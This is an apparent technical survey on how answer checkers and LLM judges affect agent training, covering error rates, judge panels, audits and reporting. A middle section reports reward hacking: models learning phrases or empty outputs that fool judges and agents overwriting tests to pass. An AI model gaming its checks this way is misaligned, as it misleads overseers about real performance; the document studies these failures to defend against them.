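In reinforcement learning, the model being trained generates attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely in the next batch. Over repeated batches, the model can adapt to the checker's mistakes. A teacher whose runs are filtered once can't do this, because it gets no feedback on which runs passed.

Let *a* again be the false-positive rate and *b* the false-negative rate. If the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, correct answers earn 1 − *b* on average and incorrect answers earn *a*. The difference between them is:

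*J* = (1 − *b*) − *a* = 1 − *a* − *b*

Methods such as GRPO subtract the average reward of a group of attempts from the reward of each, so only differences within the group affect the training. With a perfect checker, a correct answer earns 1 more than an incorrect one. With errors that strike at random, it earns *J* more on average, so the training pushes in the same direction with less force. (GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which adds another factor.)

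When *J* is positive, the model should still learn, but more slowly. At zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero it favours wrong answers.

*J* weights the two error rates equally, but the precision of a kept set depends much more on false positives. The best checker by one measure may therefore be the worst by the other. The table compares four checkers from earlier sections, with precision calculated for a solve rate of 56.7%.

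| Checker | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | *J* | Precision of the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example checker | 5% | 10% | 0.85 | 95.9% |
| DeepSeek judge | 2.7% | 19.8% | 0.78 | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B at its worst | 30.6% | 0.6% | 0.69 | 81.0% |
| Exact match on concise answers | 0% (0 of 26) | 42% | 0.58 | 100% |

Exact match has the lowest *J* of the four and the highest precision, although its zero rests on only 26 wrong answers.

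Gupta and Joshi found that experiments, mostly in mathematics and code, broadly support the theory. In one, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics problems with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, so *J* was only 0.2. Its accuracy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right.

The theory doesn't predict everything. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although *J* was 0.4. On a code benchmark with *J* fixed at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when the checker's errors were mostly false negatives and 14.6 when they were mostly false positives, so false positives did more harm. Slower learning also means a worse final model when the training budget is limited. In one study with such a budget and a penalty for moving far from the starting model, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

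Real checkers rarely err at random. A string rule that rejects certain notations will reject them every time. In one experiment, the model scored 51.8 with such a rule and 54.5 after the researchers fixed its false negatives. Models can also learn to avoid these rejections, as when a model began to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

Wrong reference answers are another repeatable error. In an experiment that used the model's own mistakes as wrong references, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The damage grew gradually because the model can't make a reference wrong by changing how it answers.

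### When the model can trigger a false positive

The damage can be much greater when some feature of an answer reliably makes the checker accept it, even if it is wrong, and the model can produce that feature at will. In Gupta and Joshi's experiment on arithmetic problems, the checker wrongly accepted any response that contained the word "python". The model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker instead accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When such a feature worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

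Training makes a trick for fooling the checker more common when the trick earns more reward on average than an honest attempt. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and the checker accepts every correct answer, so an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average. A trick that always works earns 1 and becomes more common, while one that works half the time earns 0.5 on average and becomes less common. On hard questions, where an honest attempt succeeds only 5% of the time, the second trick would also become more common, because 0.5 is well above the honest average of 0.05.

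The trick also has to appear in the model's attempts before training can reward it, so the model may never learn a very rare trick. Once the model has learned it, there is little chance of unlearning it, because when every attempt in a group uses the trick and passes, all the rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal towards honest answers.

Models trained against real judges have learned to produce outputs that the judges wrongly accept. Gupta and Joshi report that one model produced the words "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs because its judge tended to accept them. In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted. The model usually settled on these empty outputs within about 170 steps.

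A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to this risk. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than when it started. If half the answers were correct, 81% accuracy would correspond to a *J* of 0.62, and random errors at that level should only slow learning.

The counterpart for a research agent would be a judge that accepts any list containing the right name, or one that accepts answers because they come with a particular form of explanation. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on agents that carry out long tasks, so it is still unknown how easily a search agent finds such tricks.

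### Replacing a rule with a judge

Judges are easier to fool than string rules, but they also reject fewer correct answers. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two as rewards for a 7-billion-parameter search agent. Their first version used token F1, which gave the agent partial credit for sharing words with the reference answer. The second used an inexpensive judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, instead. They trained each version three times.

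The judge improved performance substantially, but Wan and colleagues show its separate effect only in learning curves and don't give a number for the gain. On 1,176 test questions, the F1 agent averaged 61.4% and the final agent 71.1%. Besides adding the judge, the team had changed the learning algorithm, improved the training questions and let the agent recover from malformed tool calls during testing. Recovering from malformed calls added 1.2 points, so the judge, the algorithm and the questions together added the other 8.5.

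F1 gives a weak signal because its scores for correct and incorrect answers overlap. On the EVOUNA answers discussed earlier, the average scores for the two groups differed by only 0.26, and this difference plays the same role as *J*. But those answers were mostly full sentences. An agent that trains on F1 can learn to write shorter answers, which would increase this difference.

The test could favour the judge-trained agent, because another Gemini model marked the answers and agreed with the training judge on 97.6% of verdicts. The agent might have learned to give answers that Gemini models accept. This is less likely because the team checked 100 of the test verdicts by hand and found strong agreement, and because training with GPT-5 Nano as the judge worked about as well.

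A better judge doesn't repair bad questions. Wan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find faulty pairs of questions and references, and discarded 62% of their original training set as a result. They then removed questions that were too easy or too hard for the agent, and the agent improved again. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better references.

The judge's verdict was the agents' reward, so they had a direct incentive to trick it. No trickery was apparent within the 320 training steps, and test scores rose, but longer training could still expose weaknesses in the judge.

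### Tricks that a student inherits

Reinforcement learning often follows a first stage of imitation, so it can start from behavior the model learned from wrongly kept trajectories. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models solved programming tasks and could cheat by overwriting the tests. The researchers first fine-tuned six models on another model's runs, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. During reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed.

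The other four cheated little or not at all, and both models that collapsed belonged to the Qwen family. Two of eight models also learned to cheat without the imitation stage, so the experiment doesn't show that imitation makes cheating more common. The difference in severity is clearer, because the true performance of the two models that cheated without imitation stopped improving but did not collapse. When the researchers filtered the imitation data by whether each run had really succeeded, the inherited cheating disappeared.

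The 1.2% is lower than the share of wrong answers that the earlier calculations predict for many kept sets, but the two figures are not equivalent. Most false positives among research trajectories are probably ordinary mistakes, such as a date one day off, which don't show the student a general way to pass the check. Runs that show a repeatable method, such as naming every candidate or supporting a guess with invented sources, are a greater concern for developers.

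The danger is greatest when both stages use the same checker, as in *OpenSearch-VL*, because the second stage then rewards any trick the student learned in the first.

### One round of filtering and many

Some of the results from reinforcement learning apply to a single round of filtering. With *p* as the true solve rate and *m* as the share of runs the checker accepts, filtering raises the share of correct runs by:

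precision − *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)*J* / *m*

If *J* is zero, the kept set is no cleaner than the teacher's unfiltered runs. When two checkers have the same *J*, the one with fewer false positives keeps the cleaner set because it accepts fewer runs. Wrong reference answers also do harm within one round of training, since the student copies the runs that repeat them.

Collapse requires repeated rounds of filtering, because a trick that passes more often than honest answers, like the listed guesses in the earlier example, takes up a larger share of the kept set each round. A developer who filters only once would see just the first step, and the teacher would have no chance to refine the trick.

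Models also need repeated feedback to learn to avoid false negatives, as the model that switched to Chinese did. In a single round, correct runs that the checker rejects are missing from the training data.

Zhang and colleagues briefly tested repeated filtering on search agents. They used the student from the first round to generate data for a second, and its accuracy rose again on all three benchmarks, including from 15.1% to 16.2% on BrowseComp. They did not run a second round that selected runs by final answer alone. They also mixed the new runs with those from earlier rounds, which would slow the spread of any trick the student had begun to learn.

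## Choosing a checking procedure and auditing it

String rules seldom accept a wrong answer but reject many correct ones. Judges can recognise correct answers that are worded differently, but they may accept near-misses or contradict the reference answer. A developer can combine the two, starting with the check whose errors are easier to predict. The table shows one workable order, with the main error each step removes and the one it may add.

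| Step | Error it removes | Error it may add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean the reference answers | Wrong verdicts caused by the reference | A "repair" that copies the teacher's mistake |
| 2. Require a marked final answer | Extraction of the wrong text, or of nothing | Loss of good runs that lack the marker |
| 3. Accept exact string matches | A judge's rejection of an answer identical to the reference | Acceptance of a different thing with the same name |
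| 4. Send the other answers to a judge | Rejection of aliases and other wordings | Acceptance of near-misses |
| 5. Set unclear cases aside | Acceptance of doubtful wrong answers | Loss of correct runs, especially on hard questions |
| 6. Audit accepted and rejected runs | None directly, but it measures the errors that remain | Mistakes by the auditors |

No recipe described so far documents all six steps. The argument for this order is based on the error rates of individual steps, not on a direct comparison of whole procedures.

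### Repairing the references

The references come first because every later step relies on them. Before running the teacher, a developer can fix problems that are visible from the question and reference alone, such as ambiguity about how precise a date must be or whether the agent must give every name in a list.

Careful readers can find problems that automated selection misses. For *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) used language models to write questions about Kiswahili and English, then had people review every question that passed the automated selection. A teaching expert read 150 Kiswahili questions, dropped 12 and corrected 9. A native speaker with expertise in early literacy then read the remaining 138, dropped 3 and edited 10, mostly to add valid answers missing from the reference lists.

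Reading thousands of references with that care would take a long time, but a developer can use the teacher's runs to decide which to read first. Lelièvre and colleagues noticed some of the missing answers because many models gave the same valid synonym. Similarly, a developer can group the rejected answers to each question and read the questions where one answer dominates. OpenResearcher had about 1,250 questions with no accepted run. Checking the most common rejected answer to each would take a person about 42 hours, at two minutes each.

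Agreement among runs is a reason to investigate the reference, but it doesn't prove the reference wrong, because all 16 runs come from the same teacher and may have read the same misleading page. If software automatically added the most common answer to the reference, it would mark the teacher's mistake as correct whenever that answer was wrong. A person should look for independent evidence before adding an alias, replacing the reference or dropping the question. After any change, the checker has to grade all the runs on that question again, because some that it accepted earlier may now be wrong.

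### Requiring a marked final answer

A fixed marker makes extraction much more reliable. *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) studied when a language model should revise an answer after retrieving evidence. The prompt specified exactly one line, beginning "Final answer:", and the code failed to extract an answer from only seven of 175,683 first drafts. These drafts were short replies written from memory, so an agent finishing a long search would probably break the format more often.

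The prompt also told the model not to hedge and to give its best answer when unsure. That makes answers easy to compare, but a developer who wants the student to report weak evidence should ask for any doubt to be stated on a separate line.

A missing marker is weak evidence about whether a strong model's answer is right. Lelièvre and colleagues used text patterns to read multiple-choice answers and sent the replies that matched no pattern to a judge. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34 of 137 replies to the English questions matched no pattern, and the judge marked all 34 correct. Counting them as wrong would have lowered the model's score from 94% to 69%. For the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 15 of 40 such replies were correct.

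The team never counts an unreadable multiple-choice reply as wrong. They either have the judge resolve it or leave it out of the score, and they record which method produced each result. A trajectory filter could follow the same rule by trying a second extraction method before discarding a run.

### Matching strings first and judging the misses

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses exact match followed by a judge for questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. An answer that matches any entry in the reference list passes immediately. If it matches none, GPT-5.6 Luna judges it. A run with no extracted answer fails without a call to the judge. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, but the check would work the same way in a filter for fine-tuning data.

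This combination accepts everything that the judge alone would accept, plus any exact matches that the judge would have rejected. Compared with the judge alone, it can therefore only reduce false negatives and add false positives. Let *a*₁ and *b*₁ be the string rule's false-positive and false-negative rates, and let *a*₂ and *b*₂ be the judge's rates on the answers that the string rule rejected. The combined rates are:

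false-positive rate = *a*₁ + (1 − *a*₁)*a*₂

false-negative rate = *b*₁*b*₂

The judge's rates in these formulas must be measured on the answers the string rule rejects, which are harder to judge than average. Suppose exact match rejects 42% of correct answers, as it did on one set of concise answers, and the judge rejects 10% of all correct answers. Multiplying these rates gives a combined false-negative rate of 4.2%. But if all of the judge's mistakes are on correct answers that exact match also rejects, the judge rejects 10 of every 42 of those answers, or 24%. The combined rate is then 10%, the same as for the judge alone, and the string match only saves money by reducing judge calls.

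A string match improves accuracy when the judge rejects answers that agree with a reference. In the tests with plausible swapped references, GPT-4o rejected 28.8% of such answers. A string match run before GPT-4o would accept the ones that repeated the reference word for word. However, it would also accept every exact copy of a wrong reference.

The string rule should be strict because the answers it accepts are never sent to the judge. Normalized match on the extracted answer is suitable, but containment and low F1 thresholds would accept wrong answers.

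### Giving the judge a way to express doubt

Most judges can only accept or reject, but the one used by Kashani Motlagh and colleagues returns one of four verdicts: equivalent, not equivalent, ambiguous or invalid. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, compares the extracted answer with the accepted answers. Its software restricts the output to a fixed format with one of these verdicts, which prevents most of the parsing errors that occur with free text.

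The extra labels had almost no effect. The judge graded four sets of 25,870 answers, and in those 103,480 verdicts it chose "ambiguous" twice and "invalid" 22 times. A human annotator who graded 960 of the answers was unsure about 14, or 1.5%. The judge's prompt lists "ambiguous" as an option but doesn't explain when to use it, so a definition with examples might make the label more useful.

That study counts both ambiguous and invalid answers as incorrect. This makes little difference because there are so few of them, but in a training filter it would be better to store them separately from rejected answers, since a doubtful answer is more likely to be correct than one the judge clearly rejected.

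Some cases are doubtful because of the grading rule. The prompt in *Return or Revise?* denies credit for "broader or narrower answers", whereas the one in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* accepts a different level of detail if the answer is correct. If the reference is "Bavaria" and the agent answers "Munich", the first prompt requires rejection and the second may allow acceptance. A developer should specify in the prompt how to grade such answers, because otherwise they will keep producing doubtful cases.

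A filter can also identify doubtful cases without relying on the judge to flag them. It can set a run aside when two judges disagree, when one judge changes its verdict when the check is repeated, or when the extractor finds several open candidates.

### When discarding doubtful runs is cheap

Discarding a doubtful run does little harm if the question has other accepted runs. In the OpenThoughts experiment, removing a random half of the training answers hardly changed the student's score. Discarding a run can do more harm on hard questions, which may have only one or two correct runs.

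Suppose the filter has a 20% chance of discarding each correct run as doubtful, independently of the others. A question with 14 correct runs loses about three of them and stays in the training data. A question with two correct runs drops out of the training data 4% of the time, and a question with one drops out 20% of the time. Doubt about the wording of the answer or the reference can remove all of a question's correct runs at once.

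Keeping every doubtful run on hard questions isn't a good solution either. When the true solve rate is 5%, the checker in the earlier example already accepts about as many wrong runs as correct ones, and the doubtful runs are probably wrong more often than the rest.

A sensible compromise is to discard doubtful runs when a question still has at least two clearly accepted ones, and otherwise have a person decide. Grouping identical answers reduces the work by letting one decision cover several runs. If nobody has time to review the doubtful runs, the developer should at least count how many questions lose their last correct-looking run. A large number would mean that the filter is making the training set easier.

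### One judge or several

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured how often judges fail on the same cases. Each judge read a long research report or coding trajectory and decided whether it met one stated requirement. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 had balanced accuracies of 94.7%, 91.7% and 91.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on requirements that were met and the accuracy on those that were not. The overlap between the judges' errors averaged only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding trajectories.

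The three models also differed in strictness. When they judged research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini tended to accept near-matches, while Claude was strict about facts and formatting. On coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 was the strict one.

The 16.1% overlap between the judges' errors is higher than the 4% or so expected if the judges were independent, and it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 between their errors. These estimates assume that each judge errs on 7.4% of cases, the average implied by their balanced accuracies, and that overlap means the errors two judges share divided by all the errors either makes.

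How many independent votes a panel is worth depends on this correlation and the panel's size. By the earlier formula for correlated runs, three judges with a correlation of 0.22 are worth 2.1 independent votes, and nine are worth 3.3. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth only two. At the same error rate, any two of those nine would share about 32% of their errors, so a large panel can add little even when the overlap between pairs of judges is low.

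The effective number doesn't give the panel's error rate. If three judges each err on 7.4% of cases and are independent, a majority vote errs on 1.6%. With an overlap of 16.1%, it errs on between 2.1% and 6.2%, depending on whether the shared errors tend to involve all three judges or only two at a time. The pairwise overlap alone therefore doesn't show whether a panel is much better than one judge or only slightly better.

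Judges of short answers may share more errors than judges of reports because they all receive the same reference answer. If that answer omits a valid alias, all judges that follow it strictly will reject the alias.

For a training filter, requiring two judges to accept may be more useful than taking a majority of three. The table assumes that each judge has a 5% false-positive rate and a 10% false-negative rate, with a correlation of 0.22 for both kinds of error.

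| | One judge | Both of two judges must accept |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1.3% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 17% |
| Precision at a solve rate of 56.7% | 95.9% | 98.8% |
| Precision at a solve rate of 5% | 48.6% | 77% |

The second judge only has to read the runs that the first accepted, which limits the extra work. It helps a lot on hard questions, where a single judge accepts many wrong runs, but losing more correct runs also does the most harm on those questions. A developer could keep the runs that both judges accept and treat the first judge's other acceptances as doubtful.

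If the budget covers a third judge or a human audit but not both, the audit is the better choice, because without human labels nobody can tell whether the third judge has made the filter more accurate.

### Why agreement between judges is not accuracy

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a filter for trajectories in which an agent delegates work to other agents. GLM-5.2 judged 4,413 trajectories, and the filter kept 2,871. To validate the judge, the researchers had GPT-6 Sol grade 100 of the same trajectories, and the two models agreed on 91% of the overall decisions.

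This figure sets an upper limit on the judges' accuracy. When two judges give opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong, so nine disagreements in 100 cases mean at least nine errors between them. Their average accuracy on the sample therefore can't exceed 95.5%, and it could be far lower, since both judges may be wrong when they agree.

Some agreement also occurs by chance. If both judges accept 65% of trajectories, about the share that the filter kept, they would agree on 54.5% even if their verdicts were unrelated. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance:

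κ = (0.91 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.80

A kappa of 0.80 shows substantial agreement, but it doesn't measure errors that the judges share. *From Procedures to Permissions* concludes that the filter isn't very sensitive to which of the two judges it uses, and the comparison supports that. Its broader claim that the result supports filtering with language models needs other evidence, and the paper provides some. Students trained on randomly filtered trajectories did worse than students trained on those the judge had accepted. This suggests that the verdicts carried useful information, but it doesn't show how many were wrong.

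Kashani Motlagh and colleagues found that their judges, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with each other on about 96.5% of the test answers. One human annotator agreed with Llama less often, on 93.2% of drafts and 91.6% of revisions. This gap suggests that the judges make some of the same errors, but it is weak evidence because the human figures come from a smaller sample with a different mix of questions, and the annotator may also have made mistakes. Both judges did use the same prompt and the same lists of accepted answers, which gave them an opportunity to make the same errors.

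An agreement rate also doesn't show which judge is stricter. The two judges disagreed on 915 drafts, and in 799 of those Llama accepted the answer while GPT-OSS rejected it. The choice of judge would therefore change the mix of errors in the kept set, even though the two agree on nearly all drafts.

### Auditing both sides

An audit compares the checker's verdicts with those of people who have worked out whether each answer is correct. It has to sample rejected runs as well as accepted ones, because false negatives occur only among rejected runs.

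Suppose a developer has 10,000 runs, of which the checker accepted 6,000 and rejected 4,000. Auditors read 200 runs drawn at random from each group. They find 8 wrong answers among the accepted runs and 30 correct answers among the rejected ones.

The precision of the kept set is 192 out of 200, or 96%, so about 4% of the kept runs are wrong. With *x* wrong answers in a sample of *n*, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval for the wrong share, where *z* = 1.96:

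[*x* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4)] / (*n* + *z*²)

If an audit of 200 accepted runs finds 8 wrong answers, the interval for the error rate runs from 2.0% to 7.7%, so the 6,000 accepted runs probably contain between about 120 and 460 wrong answers. Auditing 800 accepted runs and finding the same 4% error rate would narrow the interval to between 2.8% and 5.6%.

The checker's error rates need different denominators, so the developer first scales the sample results up to all 10,000 runs. This gives 240 wrong answers among the 6,000 accepted runs (4%) and 600 correct answers among the 4,000 rejected runs (15%).

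| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 5,760 | 600 | 6,360 |
| Answer incorrect | 240 | 3,400 | 3,640 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The false-negative rate is 600 / 6,360, or about 9.4%. The false-positive rate is 240 / 3,640, or about 6.6%. The teacher's true solve rate is 63.6%, compared with a measured rate of 60%. The 15% figure is the share of *rejected* runs that are correct, so it would be wrong to report it as the false-negative rate.

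These two rates are uncertain as well. The confidence interval for 30 out of 200 is 10.7% to 20.6%, so the false-negative rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 12.5%, even if the estimate for accepted runs is exact.

### Choosing which runs to read

The interval assumes that the sampled runs are independent, but checker errors often repeat across runs of the same question. Drawing 200 runs from hundreds of questions largely avoids this problem. If the sample were instead all 16 runs of a dozen questions, and errors within a question had a correlation of 0.5, those 192 runs would give only as much information as about 23 independent ones.

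A random sample can also miss the questions with the most errors. In the earlier example with three groups of questions, the questions the teacher never solved supplied less than 2% of the kept runs but 46% of the wrong kept runs. A sample of 200 kept runs would include only about four from that group. The developer should draw an additional sample from questions with one or two accepted runs and report it separately.

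Recording how each run passed also helps the developer see which step to improve. Suppose that string match accepted half of the 200 passing runs in the worked example, the judge accepted the other half, and all eight wrong answers were among the judge's acceptances. Then 8% of the judge's acceptances would be wrong, twice the overall rate.

Auditors should label each run for whether the answer agrees with the reference and whether it is factually correct. When an accepted answer is false, the reference needs fixing if the answer agrees with it; otherwise, the judge made a mistake. Without both labels, a developer may replace a judge that was working properly.

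Auditors also make mistakes. Peng and colleagues had two groups of people independently label 2,458 cases. The groups agreed on only 90.4%, so the team rechecked every disagreement. Short answers are easier to label than requirements for long reports, but even small error rates matter when few answers are wrong. An auditor who marks 2% of correct answers as wrong would add about four false alarms to a sample of 200, half the number found in the worked example.

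Having two people label every sampled run reduces such mistakes. If a second person reads only the runs where the auditor and the checker disagree, the audit will correct the auditor's errors that make the checker look bad but miss those that make it look good. Auditors also shouldn't see the checker's verdicts. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues hid both the judges' verdicts and the source of each answer from their annotator.

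An audit can also test whether a research finding depends on the checker. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a component to decide whether to show a model's answer or withhold it. Under exact match, it answered 30.9% of TriviaQA questions with a 14.5% error rate among those answers, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a simpler confidence filter. Exact match may have counted some correct answers as errors because they were worded differently, so the team audited 150 responses, partly by hand, and reports that the finding held, though the exact error rates are less certain than the direction of the change.

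### Cheap warning signs

A full audit takes time, but tests that need little or no human labelling find some problems. Rejected answers that recur across runs point to faulty references, as described above. Two other tests reveal problems with the judge.

The first test is to grade the same answers again. Haas and colleagues found gaps in the SimpleQA prompt this way. A developer can read the cases where the verdict changes, clarify the rule and test again. Voting over repeated verdicts helps less. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes and that further votes couldn't correct a judge's consistent errors, so stable verdicts don't prove that a judge is accurate.

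The second test is to make correct answers wrong and see whether the judge notices. The result means little without the judge's verdicts on the unaltered answers. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why, using a simulated customer-support desk with a scripted agent that always acts correctly and inserting one fault at a time into its runs. Four of the six types of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the agent's final reply unchanged.

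A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of these four types, but it flagged the correct runs just as often. It had no way to detect the faults because the reply was identical in the correct run. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, saw every step and flagged 99% of all faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 correct ones.

Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting paired discrimination:

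Δ = share of altered runs flagged − share of their original runs flagged

The first judge had a Δ of zero on the four types of fault it couldn't see. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all of those faults and none of the correct runs, for a Δ of 1. But it mostly missed a fault in the reply itself, an invented promise to the customer. It always caught one of the four versions of this promise, but it caught the other three in only one of 42 cases. A high average can therefore hide a type of error that the judge almost never detects.

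The same test works for short answers, with rejection in place of flagging. A developer takes accepted answers that people have confirmed as correct, changes one fact in each, and sends both versions to the judge with the same reference. For example, "15 March 1962" might become "14 March 1962", and "University of Massachusetts Amherst" might become "University of Massachusetts Boston". If the judge rejects 90% of the altered answers and 5% of the originals, Δ is 0.85. If it rejects altered answers no more often than originals, it isn't checking the changed fact. On this set of answers, Δ equals *J*, the difference in average reward discussed in the section on reinforcement learning.

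The alterations should resemble the teacher's real mistakes, and the results should be reported separately for each type of alteration, since a judge may catch wrong names but miss wrong dates. Rewording the correct answers without changing their meaning, as Xin did in mathematics, tests whether the judge wrongly rejects them. Neither test can replace an audit of real runs. Mohammadi warns that his inserted faults occur in different proportions from those an agent would produce.

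### What a training report should disclose

"We kept the trajectories with correct answers" doesn't tell readers how clean the data are or let them reproduce the filter. A training report should give:

- the source of the reference answers, the number corrected or removed, and how the developer found the faulty ones
- the rules for partial, hedged and multiple answers, including the margins on numbers and dates
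- the marker and code for extracting the final answer, and what happens when extraction fails
- the string rule, with its normalization, its aliases and any library settings
- the exact version of each judge, its full prompt, its token limit and the code that reads its verdict
- whether the judge sees the whole reply or only the extracted answer, and whether the same model also served as the teacher or scored the final benchmark
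- the number of runs accepted by string match, accepted by the judge, rejected, set aside as unclear and lost to technical failures
- the distribution of accepted runs per question, and the number of questions that have none
- the audit's sample sizes and raw counts for both accepted and rejected runs, with confidence intervals, the number of auditors and how they settled disagreements
- agreement between judges, if measured, reported separately from accuracy against human labels

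The developer should also release the rejected trajectories and the judges' raw replies where licences and privacy allow. Other researchers could then correct a reference answer, replace the judge and rebuild the set of accepted trajectories without running the teacher again.
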